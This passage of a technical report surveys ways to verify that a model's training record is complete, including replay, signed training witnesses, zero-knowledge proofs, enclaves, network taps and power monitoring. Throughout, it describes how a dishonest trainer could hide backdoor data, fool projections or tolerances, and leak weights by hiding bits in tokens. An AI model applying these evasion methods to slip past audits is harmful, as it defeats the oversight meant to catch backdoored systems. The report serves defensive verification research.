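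Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. Training took 18,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into the 18 segments. They then falsified the record in four ways.

| False record | Memorization test | Size of weight changes | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs spliced together | Detects it | Jumps at the splice | Should confirm it |
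| Interpolated checkpoints | Detects it | Can look normal | Should confirm it |
| Undeclared data added | Does not detect it | Jumps if few segments are affected | Detects it |
| Declared data omitted | Detects it | Can look normal if other data replaces it | Should confirm it |

A spliced record joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, which hides whatever the second run learned before the splice. The weights jump at that point, and the model's memorization of earlier segments ends abruptly. A trainer can smooth out the jump by inserting weighted averages of the checkpoints on either side, such as one 20% of the way from the first to the second, then one at 40%. The validation loss of these interpolated checkpoints can look normal, but they failed the memorization test because training on the declared data had not produced them.

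Detecting omitted data requires a more precise version of the memorization test. The verifier ranks validation items by the rise in their memorization score, finds the cutoff for the lowest 10%, and measures what share of the segment's declared items fall below it. If the trainer skipped all the declared items, about 10% of them should fall below the cutoff. If only 2% do, the trainer can have skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of the segment. In experiments that omitted 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, this estimate consistently separated altered segments from unaltered ones. It worked well for the larger models but poorly for the smallest Pythia model.

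Added data is the most important case for covert training, but the memorization test can't detect it at any sample size because the verifier doesn't know which undeclared items to test.

The verifier can detect added data only by its effect on the weights. The altered GPT-2 segments failed replay. They also moved the weights visibly further than usual, even when the addition was only 5%. Replay also detected an addition of about 3% (one thirty-second) to a segment of the smallest Pythia model.

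A careful trainer could replace some of the declared data with hidden data. The segment would then contain the expected number of items, and the weights might move a normal distance. The omission test should catch this if the trainer replaced a large share of the segment, but not if it replaced only a few documents.

### Cost, and the odds of catching an altered segment

The full procedure combines the cheap tests with a limited amount of replay:

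1. Check that the last recorded checkpoint matches the model's final weights.
2. Recompute the seed and check the starting weights and data order.
3. Run the memorization tests on 1% of the items in every segment, and look for jumps in the validation loss or the size of the weight changes.
4. Replay every segment that looks suspicious, plus a few chosen at random.
5. Reject the transcript if a replay misses the recorded checkpoint by more than the tolerance, after repeating it to rule out a fluke.

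The new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The verifier computes four losses for every 100 items trained on, and each loss takes about a third of the computation of training on an item, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%. Replay is additional. Replaying one of the 18 GPT-2 segments takes another 5.6% of the original computation, so replaying three takes about 17%.

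Suppose the tests that need little compute find nothing, and the verifier replays three of the 18 segments, chosen at random. If the trainer altered one segment, the verifier has a 3/18, or 17%, chance of picking it. If the trainer altered nine, the chance that all three picks miss them is 9/18 × 8/17 × 7/16, or about 10%, so the verifier catches the trainer about 90% of the time. Replaying nine segments improves these odds but still misses a single altered segment half of the time.

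| Altered segments out of 18 | Chance of catching, 3 replayed | Chance of catching, 9 replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 76% |
| 4 | 55% | 96% |
| 9 | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 18 | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that a replay always detects an alteration, which is true only if the alteration exceeds the tolerance. They also assume that the trainer can't predict which parts will be replayed. The verifier should therefore choose the parts only after the trainer has committed to the transcript, or derive the choice from the records, as Liu and Sharma do for each update during training.

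A buyer who thinks there is a 5% chance of tampering should lower that estimate only to 4.2% if a test with a 17% chance of detecting tampering finds none, but to about 0.5% if the test has a 90% chance. The 17% chance of detection might still discourage cheating, since it exceeds the 10% threshold in the earlier example of a trainer with $1 million to gain and $9 million to lose.

The chance of detection also depends on where the trainer puts the hidden data. Putting a large amount in one segment makes the weights change sharply there, so the verifier will replay that segment without having to find it by random sampling. If the trainer spreads the data over every segment, none stands out, but replaying any one of them can reveal it. The trainer's best option is therefore probably to put a modest amount in a few segments.

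Saving checkpoints more often would help. With ten times as many, the verifier could replay 30 of 180 short segments using the same amount of computing. Hidden data spread evenly through one of the original segments would affect ten short ones, raising the chance of catching it from 17% to about 85%. If the trainer put all of it into one short segment, the chance would fall back to 17%, but the hidden data would make up ten times as large a share of that segment and would be easier to spot in the weight changes. More checkpoints would also need more storage. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model the size of Kimi K2.5 takes about 2 terabytes, and 180 of them take about 370.

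Verifiers need to sample mainly because pretraining is too large to repeat in full. A typical fine-tune uses far less computing, so a verifier could often replay all of it from the declared starting model. For the vendor that fine-tuned an open model on 10,000 contracts, a full replay would remove the risk that sampling misses an altered step. The only remaining gap would be the tolerance allowed for differences between the replay and the record.

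### What these tests miss

The tolerance seriously limits a verifier looking for a backdoor. The 300 undeclared emails in the earlier example would add 3% to the vendor's contracts, roughly the share that replay detected in the small Pythia model, but a single poisoned contract would add only 0.01%. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that a few items can be enough to plant a backdoor, so a scheme that checks only approximately or only a sample may miss it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small copyright violations. It can also miss small direct edits to the weights. A trainer might disguise a large change by using smaller steps than it reported for part of the run, though nobody has shown whether this works without harming the model.

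The protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own data during training, so the trainer can't compute a seed from the complete dataset beforehand. The protocol therefore can't cover the last stage of Composer 2's training or the frequent updates that Cursor makes from user interactions. If data arrives in large batches, the trainer can compute a new seed from each complete batch before training on it.

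To protect the trainer's secrets, Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Before the checks, the trainer would share only hashes. The verifier needs hardware that can repeat a segment, which may be hard to get if the trainer used specialized chips. In that case, Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could rerun the chosen segment and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier would apply the same tests to those checkpoints, and the process would repeat until the remaining pieces are small enough to replay.

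Reuel and colleagues treat verifying that a particular dataset was not used as a parallel problem. Even a perfect check of the declared data would only partly solve it, because someone would still have to search that data for copies and paraphrases of the dataset.

### Replay without a tolerance

Later research has tried to remove the noise instead of tolerating it. Most of it comes from rounding that depends on the order of addition. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit number format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives a total of 0, because the format cannot represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504. For the same reason, one small multiplication in the paper comes out as 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.002 on another. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that careful settings can make training repeatable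 on one platform and software version, but generally not across different types of chip.

Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer compute in a more precise format than the model needs and round after each layer. This removes most differences between the results from different chips. Occasionally, a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds it up and another rounds it down. The trainer therefore records the rounding directions, and the auditor copies them in these cases.

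This method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip, both in training a 23-million-weight image classifier and in fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The GPT-2 log took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only around 20 of its entries. Manipulating the log would be a poor way for a dishonest trainer to plant a chosen backdoor, because it only lets the trainer choose among models that training on the declared data could have produced with slightly different rounding.

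Identical weights also make disputes much easier to settle. The trainer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree from the hashes of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, the two compare branches until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it, and the trainer can no longer explain the mismatch as hardware noise.

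Badash and colleagues' method does not require the trainer to change their process. They worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips add and round, and built software that exactly reproduces the chips' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. The auditor only needs to know which chip the trainer used. All of their test multiplications matched, including ones with 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training, but they have not yet replayed a complete training run with this software.

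The largest demonstration so far is Open-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum, the random numbers and the sequence of the data, so that each step produces identical bits on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The model has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a pretraining step on a single consumer machine and check that the result matches exactly.

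This removes the gap that the tolerance left, because one undeclared document in a replayed step should change the hash even if it moves the weights by far less than normal hardware noise. However, training ran about five times slower than with standard software. The model, trained on a tenth as much data as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, also scored lower on average in standard tests. The library that makes the arithmetic repeatable is Gensyn's proprietary product, so auditors who use it rely on software from the party they are checking.

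Exact replay doesn't make an auditor more likely to pick an altered step. An auditor who replays 1,000 randomly chosen steps of Open-1B's training has a 1.2% chance of including a particular altered step. Replaying every step on one of the chips used for training would take roughly three years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to share the work of replaying the entire run. The completeness claim for Open-1B's pretraining will then be only as strong as the least reliable auditor's report, unless several auditors replay each step.

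## Records sealed during training and cryptographic proofs

A trainer who hands over a transcript after the run has had time to alter it. Liu and Sharma try to prevent this by checking the run while it happens. A program running alongside the trainer's software writes a signed record of every update and immediately replays a random few. Zero-knowledge proofs can cover every update without showing the verifier any data or weights, but so far they are practical only for small fine-tunes.

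### What a training witness records

Liu and Sharma call the finished record a witness. It begins with a random number that identifies the run and hashes of the starting weights, the recording program and the update code, which is the compiled code that carries out one training step. The verifier allows one attempt per number and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise a trainer who cheated could keep restarting until the random checks missed it.

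Every update then goes through the same steps:

1. The program computes short codes for the current weights, the declared batch of data and the optimizer state (running averages that the training rule keeps alongside the weights), and writes them down.
2. The trainer's software performs the update, and the program writes down codes for the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. The program hashes these codes together with the previous record and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.01, it replays the update.
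4. In a replay, the program restores the earlier state and runs the declared update code on the declared batch. It compares the outcome with the code for the new weights, with the whole optimizer state, and with the value of one weight picked at random.
5. The program signs the record, derives a new signing key from a hash of the old one, and never uses the old key again.

The trainer has to commit to the result of an update before finding out whether the program will replay it. Each record includes a hash of the previous record, so changing an old record would break every later link. The codes at the end of one update must also match those at the start of the next, which leaves no gap for extra training between updates.

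The program computes an ordinary hash of the whole batch of data and a small hash of every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length. To check whether a test question was in the training data, a verifier can compute the same small hashes for the question and search the record for them. This works even if the trainer hid the question in the middle of a long document, but it would miss a paraphrase.

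A trainer might also hide data inside the update code, for example by writing the 300 private emails from the earlier example into it instead of loading them as data. The program therefore exports the code in a form that takes only the weights, the optimizer state and the batch as inputs, and measures the size of the exported code, because code that contains a lot of hidden text has to be large.

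When training ends, the verifier recomputes the code for the final weights and looks for it in the record. A full hash of the final checkpoint must also match, which would reveal a change to even one weight after the last update. The verifier can do this on a single processor core, reading the record as a stream without storing it.

### The projection of the weights

Recording all the weights at every update would be far too slow, so the program records a projection of them. It multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table of random numbers and hashes the result.

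If a row has two weights, 2 and 5, and a projection multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds the products, the result is 1.2 + 4 = 5.2. Raising only the first weight to 2.1 makes the result 5.26, so the change is visible. To hide a change to one weight, someone has to adjust the other too. For example, 2.4 and 4.7 also give 5.2. Liu and Sharma prove more generally that if the projection turns each row into *l* numbers, a change to that row can stay hidden only if it alters at least *l* + 1 weights.

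The random choice of one weight in step 4 complements the projection. Small changes show up in the projection, while a change that does not show up there must be spread over more weights, so the randomly chosen weight is more likely to be one of them. The size of that increase in likelihood is a weak point of the method.

### How much a 1% check catches

If the program replays each update with probability *p*, and a replay always exposes an altered update, the chance of catching a trainer who altered *k* updates is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

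| Altered updates | Chance of catching, 1% replayed | Chance of catching, 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 458 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If the vendor of the contract-reviewing agent adds its 300 private emails one per update, the program has a 95% chance of catching it, but only a 1% chance if the vendor puts all 300 in a single batch. A single update moves the weights only slightly, so it may not be enough to plant a reliable backdoor, but a 1% risk of being caught would not deter many trainers who wanted to try.

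Replaying scattered single updates is still much more efficient than replaying long segments. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, replaying 1% of the 18,000 updates would mean repeating about 180, compared with 3,000 for three of the 18 segments. If the trainer had altered every update in one segment, the scattered replays would catch it more than 99.9% of the time, and the three segments 17% of the time. Segment replay does better only when the trainer altered very few updates. If the trainer altered just one, replaying three segments would catch it 17% of the time, compared with 1% for the scattered replays.

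Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With 1% of updates replayed, a model with 2.02 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long to train and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They measured this on two NVIDIA chips over 100 million tokens, enough to time the method but far fewer than in a real pretraining run. Most of the extra time went into copying the optimizer state and writing the record.

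Liu and Sharma also corrupted the training data by adding, removing or substituting text, and the program detected nearly every corruption large enough to poison a model. In the same comparison, the memorization test from 2023 did poorly at detecting added data, though its designers had relied on replay to catch it. Liu and Sharma spread their corruptions evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random checks. The results therefore agree with the formula above, but they don't show that the method would catch a trainer who concentrated the hidden data in a few updates.

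### The paper's own bound

The formula assumes that a replay always exposes an altered update. This is reasonable for ordinary hidden training, because an undeclared document changes both the projection and the optimizer state. A more careful trainer could separately compute a weight change that preserves the projection, then add it during one update while keeping the optimizer state that the declared data would have produced. A replay would then expose the change only if the one weight picked at random was among those altered.

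Liu and Sharma allow for such a trainer in their proof, and the guarantee becomes very weak. The chance that *k* altered updates all pass is at most

(1 − *p* × *g*/*N*)^*k*,

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *g* is the smallest number of weights that a hidden change can touch. Suppose *g* is 21 in the model with 2.02 billion weights. With 1% of updates replayed, the guaranteed chance of catching 458 altered updates is then about 1 in 20 million instead of 99%. This is the worst case, and a useful backdoor would probably touch far more than 21 weights. But even a hidden change to a tenth of all the weights, made in one update, would have only a 0.1% chance of exposure.

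The experiments are more reassuring than the proof. Liu and Sharma took a model with 100 million weights and tried to change its behavior on chosen text, using only changes that the projection should miss. The projection still flagged every altered model they report. But they tested only one line of attack on one small model, and an attacker with a strong motive would try others. Open-1B's record avoids this problem because it has an exact hash for every step, but it makes training much slower.

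### The program that signs the record

All of these odds also depend on the assumption that the recording program can keep its signing keys secret from the trainer, even though it runs on the trainer's own machine and the trainer controls the memory, storage and training code. Anyone who extracted the keys, or made the program sign false entries, could produce a valid witness for a training run that never took place.

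Liu and Sharma protect the keys with white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that its secrets should be hard to extract even for someone who can watch every instruction. They explicitly assume that no trainer can forge the program's behavior, extract its code or modify it unnoticed. They tested the software by giving it to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and telling it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. The agent's failure is weak evidence of security, because a developer with a valuable secret could spend months on the problem and hire specialists.

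Their formal argument assumes a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. This design doesn't need the scrambling, because there would be no secret key for the trainer to steal. Generating such proofs is slower, so the working version uses white-box cryptography.

Sealed records can also expose more than the parties want. *ReplayAudit* (2026) combines them with selective replay for fine-tuning that a client outsources. The auditor receives the checkpoints, optimizer states and data batches for each stretch of training it replays. A hospital that sends patient notes to a fine-tuning service would have to show some of them to the auditor too. *ReplayAudit* leaves hiding this material to a future version that would use zero-knowledge proofs.

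### How a zero-knowledge proof of training works

In the one-weight model from earlier, an update turns the weight *w* into *w*′ according to

*w*′ = *w* + 0.02 × *x* × (*y* − *w* × *x*),

where *x* is the input and *y* the correct answer. With *w* = 2, *x* = 3 and *y* = 9, the new weight is 2.18. The trainer commits to all four numbers and then proves that the committed numbers satisfy the equation. The proof can also show that the pair (*x*, *y*) belongs to a dataset whose Merkle root the trainer published before training. The verifier learns that the update was correct and used declared data, but not what the numbers are. If the *w*′ of each update is also the *w* of the next, the proofs form a chain from the starting weight to the final one.

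Such a chain covers every update, not just a sample. A trainer who used one undeclared document in one update out of a million could not produce a valid proof for that update, except with negligible probability. No other kind of evidence comes as close to showing that the declared data includes everything used in a single run.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main techniques. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a long sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the trainer answers with a short polynomial. Each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. A trainer who starts with a false total ends up claiming a false value at a point the verifier chose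 at random, and the verifier detects this by checking the value against the commitment. For operations that are awkward to write as sums and products, such as exponentials, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

Checking a proof takes from milliseconds to a few seconds, but producing one takes a lot of computation and memory. AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many of these proofs use exact whole numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The job fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

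### What the proofs cost

Kaizen (2024) proves complete training steps, including the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights, Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one step and 0.13 seconds to verify the proof. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the earlier GPT-2 run one after another would take about six months, and GPT-2 has 12 times as many weights as the classifier. ZkAudit takes 328 seconds per step for a classifier with 3.5 million weights.

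Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that total proving time grows in proportion to the number of training steps, because these systems prove each one. Proofs are therefore much more practical for fine-tuning, which takes fewer steps and, with LoRA, changes only a small adapter. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves all three parts of a LoRA step: the model's computation on the data, the backward pass and the change to the adapter. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that proving a step takes 122 to 249 seconds on one chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Committing to the weights takes another 3 to 9 minutes.

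A correct step isn't yet a correct training run. The verifier also needs to know that the steps follow one another and that each used approved data. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, add these parts. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash of the starting model, a commitment to the dataset, and a hash of a manifest that lists the sources, licenses, data processing and training settings. The trainer then proves for each step that:

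- every item in the batch belongs to the committed dataset, and the selection followed the declared rule;
- the update followed the declared settings;
- the step began with the weights that the previous step produced.

The system combines the proofs for all steps into a single file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in under 0.2 seconds. The trainer can keep the selected items secret and still prove, for example, that medical texts made up no more than a declared share of each pass through the data.

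Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on two to four large chips. But they don't report the model's size, as Xia and colleagues note, so their speed can't be compared with that of *VeriLoRA*. For the vendor with 10,000 contracts, one pass in batches of 64 takes 157 steps. If the published times hold for batches of that size, proving the pass would take about 45 to 80 minutes with Akgül and colleagues' system and 5 to 11 hours with *VeriLoRA*. A vendor could easily wait that long for a product that it updates a few times a year.

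These proofs still need some tolerance because they replace the chip's floating-point numbers with whole numbers on a fixed scale and approximate some functions. Akgül and colleagues accept a step if each new weight lies within a set distance of the value that the formula gives. They acknowledge that a loose tolerance weakens the guarantee, while a tight one makes the proof require more computation. A trainer could use the tolerance to alter the weights slightly at every step, and nobody has measured how much hidden behavior could be added this way. The approximations also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2 to 3%.

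### A blueprint for the largest models

No existing system could prove the pretraining of a frontier model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) attributes this to the limits of current methods and argues that such a proof is possible. The paper, published in June 2026, presents a design with cost estimates, but nobody has built the system yet.

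The trainer would commit to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, the chips would hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and devices on the network would independently hash the traffic between machines. The auditor could later pick a step for the trainer to rerun, and the trainer would prove that the results match the earlier hashes. The proof would cover the chips' actual floating-point arithmetic, including rounding, so the trainer wouldn't need a whole-number version of the model.

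Even then, a complete proof of one step would be too expensive, so the auditor samples entries of each large table. If an error affects 1% of a table, the probability that 4,605 random entries would all miss it is about 10⁻²⁰. Sampling reduces the work by a factor of about 80,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, would take about 7 hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000.

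The trainer's own costs would rise by an estimated 2 to 10%, mostly because the chips have to add numbers in a fixed order. The fixed order caused a measured slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2% on a model with 7 billion weights. The other figures are projections. The suggested plan for a run of 100,000 steps is to prove ten steps in full and make about 10,600 smaller checks. This would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

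Under that plan, detection again depends on which steps are sampled. Ten full proofs in 100,000 steps have a 0.01% chance of including a particular altered step. The blueprint is much better suited to its main purpose, showing regulators that a developer didn't use more computing power than declared. If a trainer secretly uses α times the declared amount of data, *Q* random checks of the input will catch it with a probability of 1 − α^(−*Q*). For 10% extra data, 49 checks are enough to reach 99%. For 0.01% extra, which is more than enough for a backdoor, it takes about 46,000 checks.

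Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working demonstration is possible within about 36 months, and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, which nobody has yet done for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. They say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

Random hardware faults are another difficulty. A training run of this size is expected to have between 100 and 1,000 silent errors, each of which looks the same as a deliberate change to a number. The auditor would again have to decide how much mismatch to accept.

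The design also leaves out much of how companies now build agents, including training across several data centers, traffic between chips inside one machine, reinforcement learning, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the line that Composer 2 builds on, is a mixture of experts, and the last stage of Composer 2's own training was reinforcement learning. The blueprint describes these cases as extensions that would not require a new design. For reinforcement learning, the trainer would also have to commit to the scoring rule and the random seeds behind the model's attempts, so that the auditor could check that the model would have made the recorded attempts. Tasks with automatic scoring, such as code that passes or fails its tests, would be the easiest place to start.

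### Proving a result instead of a history

The October 2026 system zkLLMPoT proves how a finished model scores on an auditor's texts, not how the model was trained, despite having "proof of training" in its name. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts a text, and reveals the texts only after the trainer has committed to the finished weights. The trainer then runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights produce the claimed score.

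This takes much less computation because the proof covers a single run of the model and none of the training steps, so the amount doesn't depend on how many steps training took. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. They added up separate measurements of the main operations instead of timing one complete proof.

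| System | What the trainer proves | Largest model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each step used the committed data correctly | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step |
| *VeriLoRA* | A LoRA step was correct | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | Every LoRA step was correct and used committed data | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step |
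| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled pretraining steps match the declared run | 405 billion (estimate) | About 7 hours per full step on 1,024 chips (estimate) |
| Liang and colleagues | Fixed weights get a certain score on the auditor's texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds per test |

This proof is faster, but it doesn't cover how the model was trained. If the vendor trained its agent on the 10,000 contracts and the 300 emails, it can prove the agent's score on a set of contract questions just as easily as if it had never used the emails. Two identical sets of weights, one trained as declared and one not, would pass in the same way. Liang and colleagues warn against reading such a proof as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

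Proving a test result is still useful when that result is what the customer cares about. Because the auditor picks the questions after the trainer has fixed the weights, the trainer can't prepare the model for that test or quietly use a stronger model to pass it. If the questions are new, this deals with leaked test questions more directly than any claim about the training data. The auditor can also ask for the model's error on a specific document. An unusually low error suggests that the model trained on the document, but a normal error doesn't establish that it didn't.

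### What a flawless proof leaves open

If proofs of complete training runs come to require little computation and nobody finds a flaw in them, the vendor could prove that its agent's weights came from a declared starting model and a committed dataset, with nothing else added during training. This would settle the completeness claim for that run.

The proof would not show that the committed data is clean, since it would cover a poisoned contract among the 10,000 like any other. The manifest has the same limitation. Akgül and colleagues can prove that every item carries an approved license code, but the person or program that assigned the code may have been wrong. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* makes a similar point about oracles, which are systems that certify where data came from. An oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is right.

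A zero-knowledge proof hides the training data from the verifier, who then can't search it for planted documents. The trainer could still prove some general facts about the data. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, for example, it could prove that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the dataset. That might help limit toxic text, but the classifier is unlikely to flag a well-made poisoned contract, which looks like any other contract. It would be better for a trusted third party to read the data and confirm that the data's hash matches the commitment in the proof.

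The starting model leaves a similar gap. Liu and Sharma allow fine-tuning from an existing model, and assume that a trainer can't hide much in the starting weights because the verifier can inspect them. This seems too optimistic, since nobody can read a model's training history from its weights. If the starting model has a backdoor, it may survive even if every later training step is correct. As with proof-of-learning, the verifier would need proofs that go back to randomly initialized weights.

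A proof about one training run also cannot rule out another run. The vendor could copy the certified weights, fine-tune the copy for an hour without recording anything, and install it in its product. The proof would still be valid for the original weights, but the identity claim, that the product runs those weights, would be false.

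## Training outside the record and changes after the audit

If a vendor fine-tunes a copy of its certified weights without declaring it and deploys the result, an auditor can look for evidence of the training or check whether the product still runs the certified weights. Checking the product is usually easier because it runs in known places, while a short fine-tune could happen on any suitable computer.

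### Hardware that signs what it ran

Most servers contain a trusted platform module, a small security chip. As the server starts, the module records hashes of the server's firmware, boot program and important system files, and it can later sign these records with a key that the owner can't extract. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype, AICert, that uses the module to tie the code, settings and data of a fine-tune to the resulting weights. Any change to the software also changes the hashes. The prototype handled only fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's cloud, and no third party had audited it.

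A trusted execution environment, or enclave, protects a program while it runs by encrypting its memory so that the machine's operator can't read or change it. A remote party checks an enclave through a process called attestation. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and the remote party traces the signature back to the manufacturer (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). NVIDIA has extended attestation to its AI chips and encrypts the links between them. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a customer can verify that a chip is a genuine NVIDIA model running in its protected mode.

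Suppose the vendor fine-tunes on its 10,000 contracts inside an enclave. If the training program hashes everything it reads and the weights it produces, the signed result would support a completeness claim for that run. But if the program can fetch files after launch without hashing them, the vendor could feed it the 300 emails and the signature would still be valid. A verifier therefore has to read the program as well as check its hash.

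Enclaves on ordinary processors are more widely available than enclaves on AI chips, but they are usually too slow to train a large model. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the enclave keeps the weights and random numbers, sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected AI chip, and recomputes a random sample of the results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lets a fine-tune run at full speed on standard chips that record commitments, and has an enclave recompute parts of it afterwards. Both designs are practical, but like replay, they check only a sample of the work, so they may miss a single altered step.

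All of this requires trust in the manufacturer and in whoever has physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that current products give up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed, which is a serious weakness if the developer owns the hardware. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited access to a chip can generally defeat its attestation, and proposes physical inspections, since most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide. Renting the machines from a cloud provider also helps because the developer can't open them, though the verifier has to trust the provider instead.

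Even flawless attestation covers only the participating machines, so it can't rule out that the vendor did more training on other computers.

### Watching the machines from outside

An auditor can get independent evidence by observing the network traffic between machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include this in their blueprint because the trainer would otherwise produce every commitment itself and could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. In the stronger version, the auditor owns a passive tap, a device that copies and hashes the traffic. The weaker version uses network cards with signed software, which are easier to install but require trust in the card's maker. Neither version captures traffic between chips in the same machine, so a fine-tune that fits on one server could go undetected.

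Taps also produce too much data to store in full. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that the traffic from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to store random samples or analyze the data as it passes. The paper describes tapping individual chips as very difficult.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves the data center. The operator keeps the original data. An auditor later picks hashes at random, and a separate secure facility checks whether the declared work reproduces the matching data. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 picks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. Passive splitters in the optical cables let each side check what the other's equipment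 sends, so the design needs no processor that both sides trust.

This device is meant to stop the results of a hidden fine-tune from leaving the data center, but it can't prevent the fine-tune itself. Small results are much harder to contain. Replaying an AI model's answers to check them currently requires some tolerance for mismatches, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use it to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak 40 megabits per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take just over two days to leak, but a 100-megabyte adapter would take 20 seconds. If the altered model stayed inside and answered customers, replaying a sample of its answers with the declared weights could expose it. Nobody has built the device yet, and guards would still have to watch for other routes out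 of the building, such as radio.

A chip's electricity use may also reveal undeclared training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained a detector only on declared work, which consisted of idling and answering requests, and it flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden between requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It also flagged LoRA training. These results are encouraging, but the model had only 168 million weights, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adapts to the detector.

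The detector also depends on a reference recording that is free of undeclared training. Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows of declared work that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed all of the hidden training in a test where training and inference shared the chip, and it raised no extra alarms. It still flagged more than 99% of openly run training, so testing it with such training would not have revealed the problem.

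A power meter for the whole building is much easier to install than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter designed to detect the regular rhythm of a large training run, about one cycle per second. It detected at least 96% of runs whose operator did not try to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate. But the simulated data center always had several small fine-tunes running as permitted background work, and the meter was not designed to detect an additional one.

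### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is meant to cover all of a data center's chips. In the version that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes, the data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets inspectors check it, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Shavit's 2023 proposal adds the weight snapshots described earlier and tracks chips from the factory onward so that nobody can secretly stockpile them.

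This works well against hidden pretraining because pretraining is so large. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. For a model with 70 billion weights, this gives:

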